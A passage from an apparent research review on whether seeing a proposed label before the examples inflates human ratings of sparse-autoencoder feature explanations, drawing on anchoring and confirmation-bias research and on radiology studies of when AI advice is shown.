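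Measured against this reference, all three experts' sessions produced too many rejections. They recovered between 55% and 75% of the "Well-Explained" features and between 67% and 87% of the noisy ones. These figures include the classifier's decisions, which were much less accurate than the experts' own, so they are weak evidence of how the experts read. Still, the excess rejections were not limited to the session in which the expert read the labels first.

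An early mistake can affect other features even if the expert corrects it later, because each Stage 2 verdict helps train the classifier that judges the remaining features. A wrong "Need Revision" can therefore spread to features with similar statistics. The Stage 3 classifier chooses only between kinds of failure, so a well-explained feature that arrives there by mistake stays misclassified unless an expert inspects it. The labels from P2's classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.23, compared with 0.29 for P1 and 0.25 for P3, but there is no evidence that the three errors caused this small difference.

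Kim and colleagues conclude that such systems should enforce an "evidence-first workflow", in which users look at the examples before they consult the clusters. This is sensible advice, and P2's behaviour suggests that enforcement is needed, because P2 read the clusters first even though the examples were at the top of the screen. The advice would also apply to DECODE's first stage, where the label is above the examples.

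### No other direct comparison

No other published study appears to test how reading order affects ratings of network features. Several recent studies are similar, but they vary something other than reading order or have no comparison group.

In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), AI practitioners interpreted features using two kinds of description, one in ordinary language and one in a structured notation. The study randomised which kind they saw first, with half starting on each. This controls for practice, but it can't show whether reading a description before the examples changes a judgment. The researchers also chose only features with accurate descriptions of both kinds, so participants never saw a wrong label.

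In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories with GPT-4o's suggestions available for reference. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a kappa of 0.79. No second pair worked unaided, so we can't tell how much of this agreement came from the features and how much from the shared suggestions.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) came closer to having the necessary data. Three psychologists and a language model independently judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The psychologists kept 138 and the model kept 286, with 103 in common, so the model approved 183 that the psychologists rejected. In the final procedure, however, a psychologist starts from the model's labels, checks them, and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three. Those 183 candidates could be used to test whether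 seeing the labels inflates approval. If psychologists who could see the model's verdict approved many of them, the verdict would be the likely reason.

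## Why would a suggested explanation make examples seem to fit?

Psychologists have found several ways a suggestion can pull later judgments towards it. Most would make a rater who reads the label first too generous, but a few would make the rater too strict. None of the experiments described here used network features. In the most similar ones, doctors looked for signs of disease after someone had suggested a diagnosis.

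### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known anchoring experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. In another of their experiments, participants had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. A feature rater who reads a few snippets and extrapolates to the rest would be doing something similar.

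Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Epley and Gilovich (2001) later described the adjustment as a loop. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, decide this is too high, lower it a little and check again. They stop at the first plausible value, which is the one nearest the anchor. In the "legal disputes" example, suppose Anna would accept any overall score from 3.1 to 3.6. If she starts by assuming the label fits perfectly, she works down from 4 and stops at 3.6.

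If adjustment works this way, people with less time should complete fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was either double or half the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after the high numbers, but a time limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. The limit roughly halved the time people took, although they didn't report feeling more hurried. The other three studies found no effect of time either. Anchoring was inconsistent when participants answered on a visual scale, and it disappeared when they chose between two options. Many fit ratings use a scale or a yes-or-no question, so they may be less prone to this kind of anchoring than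 open-ended estimates.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed a different explanation, called selective accessibility. They asked some participants whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140. Neither age is possible, but when participants then estimated his age at death, the first group's average was 50 and the second group's was 67. According to *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999), people answer the before-or-after question by looking for knowledge that agrees with the anchor, and that knowledge then comes to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. A rater who asks "could this be about legal disputes?" would likewise think of courts and lawyers first, and would have them in mind when scoring.

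This explanation has done badly in later tests. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with an established test of the theory and a fifth with a different method. None supported the theory, though Harris and colleagues still regard anchoring itself as remarkably robust. Bahník (2021) asked people to name an example of a category after they had compared it with an anchor, and reported the result in the paper's title, *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. These failures are less relevant to feature ratings because they concern what people retrieve from memory. A feature rater has the evidence on the screen and could still interpret it selectively.

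Bahník and Strack (2016), who support the theory, found in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* that anchoring did not occur when the comparison brought up information people would have thought of anyway. By analogy, a label should have little effect when the examples already make the pattern obvious, as the first five "legal disputes" snippets do.

### From numbers to labels

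Numerical anchoring is well established, whatever its cause. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring, in a test based on Jacowitz and Kahneman's (1995) *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, combined 1,280 comparisons between people shown high anchors and people shown low ones. The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The difference remained large after corrections for publication bias, but it varied greatly from study to study.

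The anchoring effect of 0.8 standard deviations comes from comparing a high anchor with a low one, whereas only one group sees a suggestion when label-first ratings are compared with label-free ones. If high and low anchors pull equally hard, one anchor alone has about half the effect, so label-first ratings should not be expected to be inflated by the full 0.8.

A label also differs from the numbers in these experiments because words such as "legal disputes" are not a point on a four-point scale. The meta-analysis found weaker or no anchoring when the anchor measured something other than what people had to estimate, such as when they saw a length before estimating a weight. The automated score that DECODE displays beside the label is much closer to a numerical anchor, and raters might be drawn towards it even if the label had no effect.

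Anchoring was weaker or absent when people knew the number was random, but raters have reason to think a proposed label is informative. Anna might reasonably give it some weight, since whoever wrote it may have seen more examples than she has. If she does, her rating is no longer independent evidence that the label is right.

*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that suggesting a serious disease to a doctor is different from showing them an arbitrary number, because the suggestion gives them a specific hypothesis to test. If the doctor keeps that hypothesis despite contrary evidence, the cause may be confirmation bias. A proposed label also gives a rater a specific hypothesis to test, so confirmation bias may likewise be the cause if the rater keeps the label despite contrary examples.

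Experiments with verbal anchors are rare. Röseler and colleagues describe one by Yik and colleagues (2019), in which participants inferred the feelings of characters in stories. The anchors had a stronger effect under time pressure. This suggests that anchoring can occur with words as well as numbers, but judging a character's feelings differs considerably from judging what eight snippets have in common.

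### Testing a label on examples that activate the feature

Wason (1960) told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it obeyed the rule. The rule was that the numbers increased. Only six participants reached it without first announcing a wrong one. Someone who suspected "each number is two more than the last" would typically propose 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time. Proposing 1-2-9, which breaks that pattern, would have exposed the mistake.

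Klayman and Ha (1987) called this a positive test strategy: people test cases that they expect to fit their hypothesis. They argued that people don't necessarily do this to protect the hypothesis. In Wason's task, every set that fits "add two" also fits the true rule, so a positive test always gets a "yes". If the true rule had been "three even numbers that go up by two", the positive test 3-5-7 would have gotten a "no".

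In feature rating, the researcher has usually already chosen inputs on which the feature is active, and the rater checks whether the label fits them. This can show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. For example, if a feature is active on lemons, limes, oranges and grapefruit, and inactive on apples, pears, bananas, bread, cheese and bricks, the label "fruit" is too broad, but it fits every input the rater sees.

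| Proposed label | Active inputs it fits | Inactive inputs it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "lemons" | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| "citrus fruit" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| "fruit" | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| "food" | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |

A rater who sees only the active inputs sees only the first two columns. "Lemons" fails there, but the other three labels fit every input. More active inputs wouldn't help, because every citrus fruit is also a fruit and a food. The rater needs to see inactive inputs, such as an apple or a piece of bread, to tell that a label is too broad.

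This flaw is in the evidence, so it affects careful raters too, but reading order can make it worse. A rater who has written "citrus fruit" before seeing the label will notice that "fruit" is less specific, but one who reads "fruit" first sees that all four examples are fruits and has no reason to think of a narrower description. When raters see the label first, their ratings should therefore be most inflated for broad labels, even if none of the examples is ambiguous.

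Klayman and Ha pointed out that positive tests are often sensible, particularly when the thing being explained is rare. Most SAE features are active on very few inputs. Suppose that, out of a million texts, 1,000 activate a feature and 1,000 fit its label, with 800 doing both. A researcher who tests a text that fits the label has a 20% chance of finding one that doesn't activate the feature. A researcher who tests a text that doesn't fit the label has only a 200 in 999,000 chance, or about 0.02%, of finding one that does activate it. Testing texts that fit the label is therefore a good way to find its mistakes, as long as some of those texts might not activate the feature. Searching for "lawsuit" among examples that all activate the feature can't turn up a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature.

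### What the rater sees in an ambiguous example

An early guess can also affect what people see. Bruner and Potter (1964) projected eight colour slides that started out blurred and gradually became sharper. They stopped at a point where most people still couldn't recognise the object, and asked what it was. The more blurred the picture had been at the start, the fewer people identified it at the end, although the final picture was equally sharp for everyone. They concluded that viewers form a guess from the blurred picture and keep it until something obviously contradicts it.

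Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, offer another explanation, that viewers divide the picture up wrongly at the start and then continue to see it that way. They describe an earlier study in which people looked at a blurred photograph of a small black puppy with a dark shadow under it. Some took the shadow for part of the animal and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. A viewer who makes this mistake can reject one wrong guess after another without getting any closer to "puppy". As evidence, Rohrlich and colleagues cite an experiment with fragmented pictures in which telling people whether each guess was right hardly sped up recognition. In their own experiments with blurred line drawings, early views still delayed recognition after a 105-second gap filled with other pictures.

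Such errors seem most likely with image features, since a rater may have to decide which part of a highlighted patch matters. Words with several meanings, such as "appeal", cause a weaker version of the problem in text. Raters who see the label after the examples can also get stuck on their own first guess, so a low rating from them is not always more accurate than a rating from someone who saw the label first.

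Medical studies come closer to label-first rating, because someone other than the rater supplies the hypothesis. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) gave four expert radiologists 50 chest X-rays of young children. The radiologists looked for five signs of bronchiolitis, a viral lung infection, and then rated how likely the disease was. Each X-ray came with a short note that either listed "fever, cough and tachypnea" (rapid breathing), the usual symptoms of bronchiolitis, or described a healthy child having a check before an operation.

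Of the 50 films, 26 were ambiguous, and the researchers paired each of these with one note for two of the radiologists and with the other note for the other two. The clear-cut films always came with a matching note, and the first seven films were all of this kind, so that the notes would seem trustworthy. For the ambiguous films, the average share on which the radiologists reported a given sign was as follows:

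| Ambiguous films | Note suggests bronchiolitis | Note suggests a healthy child |
|---|---|---|
| From healthy children | 28% | 14% |
| From children with bronchiolitis | 32% | 34% |

The note changed both the signs the experts reported and their diagnosis. A misleading note doubled the signs they reported on films from healthy children but made almost no difference on films from children with the disease. If feature raters behaved the same way, reading the label first would raise the ratings of wrong labels more than those of correct ones, making good and bad labels harder to tell apart. However, the difference between the two kinds of film was significant in one analysis but not in another, and the overall effect of the notes became marginal (p = 0.09) when the researchers left out answers of "equivocal".

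An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that experts can do this without a note. Three radiologists read the same 50 films twice, a week apart, with no information about the children and no request for a diagnosis. In 16 of the 150 pairs of readings, a radiologist changed their mind about all five signs. All five changed in the same direction in 14 of those cases, compared with about one expected if the radiologists had judged each sign separately. They seem to have formed an overall impression of each film and judged the doubtful signs to match. Snippet ratings may likewise depend on one another, in which case eight ratings from one rater provide less evidence than eight independent judgments.

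LeBlanc (1996), in *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, uses a model of reading to explain how a suggested diagnosis could make signs seem to fit. People recognise a letter more easily in a word than on its own. In the model, partly recognised letters activate a word, which then strengthens the letters it contains, including letters that aren't there if the word is wrong. In the same way, a suggested disease could make ambiguous signs seem clearer, and a proposed label could make ambiguous snippets seem to match it. In her experiment, novices with a diagnosis in mind reported more of its signs, regardless of how strongly they believed in it.

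Several later studies support this. *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy and Identification of Clinical Features* (Leblanc, Norman and Brooks, 2001) examined how a suggested diagnosis affects both the conclusion and the signs reported. LeBlanc's doctoral thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, used photographs of patients and heart traces. Making the suggestion less credible changed the diagnoses a great deal but changed the signs reported only slightly. Telling feature raters that a label comes from an unreliable model might therefore lower the overall score they give without changing how they read the examples.

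There is also evidence that a suggestion can make people more accurate. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000) showed students and experts photographs of patients, three quarters of them from textbooks. Each photograph contained a clear sign of the patient's illness, but people often overlooked it. Both groups reported more of these signs when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis, and they did so because they noticed more of what was in the picture, not because they were readier to report signs. The result probably differs from that of the X-ray study because these signs were clear once noticed, while the X-ray films were ambiguous. A label could likewise help raters read clear examples more accurately but distort their reading of ambiguous ones.

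### Assuming that the label is right

To check a label, a rater has to suppose for a moment that it is correct. Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possible outcome, and found that this generally made them more confident that it was true. In one experiment (Carroll, 1978), people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Koehler argued that when people treat a hypothesis as true, even temporarily, they interpret the whole problem in terms of it and find it harder to switch to an alternative.

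This predicts that asking Anna to explain how each snippet fits "legal disputes" could raise her rating, even though it looks like a way of making her more careful. Asking her only whether each snippet fits should do less harm. It also predicts that raters will be more confident when they are given a hypothesis than when they have to think of one. According to LeBlanc's account, Koehler (1994) found that people who generated their own alternatives were less confident in their judgments than people who evaluated alternatives supplied by others. Ben, who had to consider what else the snippets might have in common, should therefore be less sure of his answer than Anna is of hers.

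Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a formula for such judgments. The probability that people assign to hypothesis A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is how much support each hypothesis seems to have as described. The description matters because people don't think of everything it covers. Participants put the chance that a person had died of "a natural cause" at 58%, but the figure rose to 73% when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

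When a screen shows one label, the only alternative is "something else", which brings little to mind. That alternative has low support, s, so the label seems more probable than it should. Naming rival labels may not correct this. LeBlanc found that rivals lowered people's belief in a hypothesis only if the rivals were plausible. When the original hypothesis was far stronger than its rivals, adding them raised people's belief in it. In the vision study that showed raters four descriptions of each neuron, three poor descriptions could thus have made a mediocre fourth look good.

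### Labels that fit almost anything

Forer (1949) gave 39 students what he said was an individual personality sketch based on a test they had taken. They all received the same text, compiled largely from an astrology book. It said, for example, that the reader had unused abilities and was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

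Such statements are true of most people, so the students had reason to accept them. Their mistake was to take a good match as evidence that the sketch described them in particular. Raters can make the same mistake with a feature label such as "words used in formal or descriptive contexts", because they can find something formal or descriptive in nearly any text. The comparison is imperfect because people may accept flattering statements about themselves more readily than a dull description of a feature.

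Under the Barnum effect, a vague label should get a high rating with any feature, so it would score almost as well in a wrong-label control as with its own feature. A specific label might benefit if raters read one or two ambiguous snippets generously, but it would score badly with the wrong feature. Reading order should also matter, because someone who reads a vague label first can fill in the missing details from the examples, while someone who has already written a specific description can see that the label leaves them out.

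### When a label lowers the rating

A suggestion can also push judgments away from itself, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Herr, Sherman and Fazio (1983) found that moderate examples of a category drew later judgments towards them, while extreme examples could push them away. Schwarz and Bless (1992) showed that the same information can do both. People who had been thinking about politicians involved in scandals rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, but other individual politicians as more trustworthy. Schwarz and Bless suggest that people included the scandals in their picture of politicians as a group, but used them as a standard of comparison for individuals.

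A label could make a snippet seem to fit better or worse. If Anna treats "legal disputes" as part of what a snippet means, an ambiguous snippet will seem to fit. If the label makes her picture a dramatic murder trial and she compares each snippet with that picture, a dispute over a tenant's deposit may seem a poor match. A label that evokes a strong typical image, such as "courtroom drama", is probably more likely to make snippets seem a poor match than a plain one.

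Examples can also affect one another. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987) found that an unattractive face seemed even less attractive after an attractive one, but more attractive when the two appeared side by side. If this holds for feature examples, weakly activating snippets would get lower ratings when shown one at a time after strong ones, and higher ratings when all the snippets are on one screen. An experiment on label order would have to use the same layout in every condition so that effects of layout aren't mistaken for effects of label order.

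Raters can be strict for a simpler reason. The DECODE expert, for example, searched for the word "missing" and overlooked paraphrases. The expert was using a positive test but defined a match too narrowly. Unlike literal search, contrast should lower ratings even when the rater has understood every example.

These opposing effects could cancel out. If literal search lowered the ratings of narrow labels by half a point and generous reading raised those of broad labels by the same amount, the average rating would not be inflated, even though almost every individual rating would be wrong.

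### Considering the opposite

Warning people about bias does little. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) told participants that a number they had seen might influence their estimate of how many doctors were in the local phone book, and asked them to correct for it. Their estimates were still higher than those of people who had seen no number. In *Misleading one detail*, 51 hospital doctors diagnosed ten written cases that each contained one misleading detail. They were wrong in 90% of cases, compared with 30% when the researchers removed the detail. A warning about misleading information did not make them more accurate.

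A more specific instruction works better than telling people to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to evaluate, one supporting each side. People told only to be fair still preferred the study that agreed with them. The bias disappeared among people told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to numbers in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asking car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. Experts who first gave reasons why that price might be wrong were less influenced by it.

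Such methods also reduced anchoring in larger studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker effects in experiments that tried to counter the bias. A preprint of the same meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which countermeasures again reduced anchoring but incentives did not. Paying feature raters for accuracy may therefore help less than giving them a specific question to answer.

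The medical evidence is less encouraging. In *Limiting the playing field*, LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004) taught students ten heart conditions, then asked them to list everything they could see on new heart traces, each with a suggested diagnosis. They told some students that the trace showed one of three named conditions, while others had to consider all ten. Naming the three alternatives did not reduce the suggestion's influence on what students reported. LeBlanc's doctoral thesis also found that people did not reinterpret the evidence when a rival diagnosis came later.

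The difference may be that the car experts had to produce reasons against the suggestion, while the students only received alternatives. Timing could also matter, because once Anna has read the hedge snippet as a property lawsuit, asking her to consider the opposite may lower her final score without changing that reading. It would be safer to ask her, before she sees the snippets, what a dispute outside the law would look like.

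"The opposite" is also less clear for a label than for a price, which can only be too high or too low. The label "legal disputes" could be too narrow, too broad or about the wrong thing altogether. Telling raters to look for snippets that don't fit would help them catch a label that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad, since every activating example would still fit. To catch a broad label, a rater would have to think of inputs that match it and check whether the feature is active on them.

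## What do user studies of explainable AI show about order?

Explainable AI is research on systems that give reasons for their answers, such as a heatmap of the areas of an X-ray that most affected the answer. Some studies in this field and in medical imaging compare people who see an AI's answer straight away with people who first record their own. Those who see it straight away usually agree with it more. They are not always less accurate, because the AI is often right and people who record their own answer first rarely revise it.

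### Recording an answer before seeing the AI

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. An AI tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that reached 60%. Eleven of the radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight gave answers for all 33 findings before seeing the AI's output, and could then change them. The reference answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images independently.

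Final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second (p = 0.04). The gap looks small partly because most findings were plainly absent and "no" was filled in by default. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, and the groups differed more on those.

| Share of findings that radiologists reported | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| All findings the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
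| Flagged, not urgent | 76% | 65% |
| Flagged, urgent | 67% | 65% |
| Flagged, of a type on which experts often disagree | 73% | 64% |
| Findings the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |

The six-point gap for all flagged findings has a p-value of 0.07, below the study's threshold of 0.1. For findings on which experts usually agree, the gap was almost zero. The researchers added the breakdown by type after seeing the main results, but it fits the earlier suggestion that labels influence raters most when the examples are ambiguous.

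A second comparison isolates the effect of the flag. A finding with a confidence score of 59% is almost as likely to be present as one with 61%, but only the second gets a flag. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, the share of findings reported rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose from 25% to 40%. In a model fitted to all the scores, the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the output at once and 11 for those who answered before seeing it (p < 0.01).

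The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of these revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 1,160 of the 10,560, so these additions raised the share of flagged findings they reported from about 61% to 65%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seeing the AI's output from the start raised this share by about ten points, compared with about four for seeing it after answering.

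Agreeing with the AI more should have made the first group more accurate, because the AI was right on 94% of findings. In fact, accuracy was 91% in the first group and 90% in the second, a difference that was not significant. The first group also agreed more with the AI's mistakes. This is clearest for the findings on which experts usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable:

| Accuracy on these findings | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
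|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, showing its answer at once changes overall accuracy by

2q − 4(1 − q) percentage points,

which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The exact threshold means little, since these differences are about the size of their margins of error. But the calculation shows how early advice can raise average accuracy even though it makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. For someone checking feature labels, catching mistakes is the main purpose, so a gain in average accuracy would be little comfort.

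Seeing the AI's output immediately also made the radiologists agree more with one another (kappa 0.55 versus 0.49). This supports the earlier suspicion that the two researchers in *From Input to Output* agreed partly because they had read the same interpretation.

Answering first did not take extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual radiologists varied widely. The group that answered first found the AI less useful, rating it helpful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported an urgent finding the AI had not flagged, they asked for one in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group.

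Studies of people without medical training have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first slightly improved predictions, one in which it made no difference, and one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

### When early advice made doctors more accurate

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found a clear advantage for showing the AI's answer first, which they had not expected. They ran two studies with simulated AI advice:

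- Twelve radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee scans, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist saw the advice at once for half the scans and answered first for the other half. Half of the advice in each condition came with a heatmap.
- Forty-four heart specialists and trainees diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), with advice that was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned 23 of them to see the advice at once and 21 to answer first. Everyone later saw a written explanation and could revise their diagnosis.

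| Average accuracy | Knee scans, less expert | Knee scans, more expert | ECGs, trainees | ECGs, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 77% | 81% | 45% | 66% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 84% | 85% | 63% | 68% |
| Own answer first, then advice and explanation | 73% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| Advice at once | 81% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Advice at once, with explanation | 83% | 86% | 82% | 82% |

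The effect of order was significant in both studies. In the ECG study, it was 0.90 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means everyone in one group did better than everyone in the other. For knee scans, it was 0.46, and the table shows that it came from the heatmaps. Radiologists who answered first did at least as well as those who saw the advice at once when there were no heatmaps, but worse when there were. With heatmaps, the less expert radiologists also fell below their unaided accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues found that the heatmaps made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was right.

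The ECG result is harder to dismiss, because copying the AI would have given an accuracy of 70%, and readers who saw its diagnosis at once reached 82% or 83%. They must have corrected at least 40% of its mistakes, even if they accepted all its correct answers. The specialists who answered first improved only from 66% to 68% after seeing the same advice. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people defend a diagnosis they have already committed to, but examine someone else's more critically when they start with it.

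In the ECG study, only the group that answered first gave unaided diagnoses, so we can't check whether the two groups were equally skilled. The doctors also wrote their diagnoses in free text, so those who answered first had to think of a diagnosis, while those who saw one at once only had to recognise that it fit. Feature raters, who often overlook grammatical patterns, may also have difficulty thinking of a label themselves.

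Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend asking doctors at regular intervals to answer before they see the AI's advice. Without a record of their unaided answers, nobody can tell whether the advice is improving their decisions.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

In both experiments, the researchers compared people's overall performance with good and bad advice. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026), in *European Radiology*, focused on bad advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus heatmaps. The advice was a rating, on a standard scale, of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

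| Cases in which radiologists were misled by altered advice | AI only | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first: radiologist followed the wrong rating | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| AI shown second: radiologist gave up a correct rating | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

The two rows measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that order made almost no difference. The first row counts as misled some radiologists who saw the AI first but would have chosen the wrong category anyway. The second row counts only people who had the right answer and abandoned it, so it is better evidence that the advice did harm.

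It also shows that recording an answer first doesn't always protect people. These radiologists gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases with wrong advice, while the veterinary radiologists revised only 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI. The type of scale may be one reason, since moving a rating by one category is a smaller concession than changing "absent" to "present". Fit ratings usually have four or five points, so raters who learn a model's or colleague's score might move towards it just as easily.

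Heatmaps halved misled decisions here but made matters worse for the knee scans. The heatmap session was the last of the three, so practice may explain part of the improvement. With only six radiologists, the study is too small to settle whether explanations help. It used an unusually high error rate by design, so the results show what wrong advice can do but not how often it misleads radiologists in practice.

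Other mammography studies confirm that wrong advice has a strong effect, though they did not vary the order. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

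Wrong advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a 2026 experiment in *Radiology* that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked less often and for less time. This is closer to confirmation bias than to anchoring, because the suggestion affected how much evidence people gathered.

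People can also change an answer for good reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, roughly as many said they had overlooked something shown in the AI's output as said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust. Asking feature raters why they changed a rating after seeing a label could help separate those who noticed something they had missed from those who deferred to the label.

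### First impressions of the system

People can anchor on a single answer or on an early impression of how good the whole system is. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied early impressions in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. They analysed data from 110 university students who used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. All the students checked the same rules, but some started with those the tool handled well and others with those it handled badly.

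Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they trusted it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, and order explained about 6% of the variation between students in each case.

Half of the students also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer and the tool's confidence in what it had detected. The explanations did not reduce mistakes. When students predicted whether the tool would match a picture to a search, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations (guessing would give 50%), but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

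*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues) used a task more like feature rating, because people judged a machine's explanation rather than its answer. Participants saw a blurred photograph of a person with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first of two experiments, 359 people judged 40 boxes, 60% of which were correct. One group saw most of the wrong boxes early, another saw most of them late, and a third saw them evenly spread.

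The order of the errors had little effect. Participants' own boxes covered about 76% of the face in all three groups. On difficult photographs where the AI's box was wrong, people who had seen many early errors stayed slightly closer to their own judgement, with final boxes that overlapped the AI's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, 354 people judged two sets of photographs and believed that the researchers had updated the AI in between. Errors in the first set did not affect how much they agreed with the AI in the second.

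The first experiment also suggests that people can reject a wrong proposal when they know what a right one looks like. Half of the wrong boxes missed the face entirely and half covered a quarter of it, so perfect corrections would still have overlapped the wrong boxes by 12.5% on average. The actual overlap was 14% on easy photographs and 22% on difficult ones. The proposed box therefore had little influence when people could make out the face. However, every participant saw the box from the start, so we can't tell from this study how they would have done without it.

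Feature raters usually judge many labels from the same model, and they could form an early impression of it in the same way. A run of good labels might make them lenient towards the next one. If one group happened to see the best labels first, researchers could mistake that leniency for an effect of reading the label before the examples.

### How much weight should advice get?

Following advice is not necessarily a bias. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a formula that helps separate reasonable trust from anchoring. In a choice between two answers, a person's final odds are

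(odds from the case itself)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (odds beforehand)^γ

For an unbiased person, α, β and γ all equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, so the AI's answer counts for too much. Confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1, so earlier beliefs count for too much.

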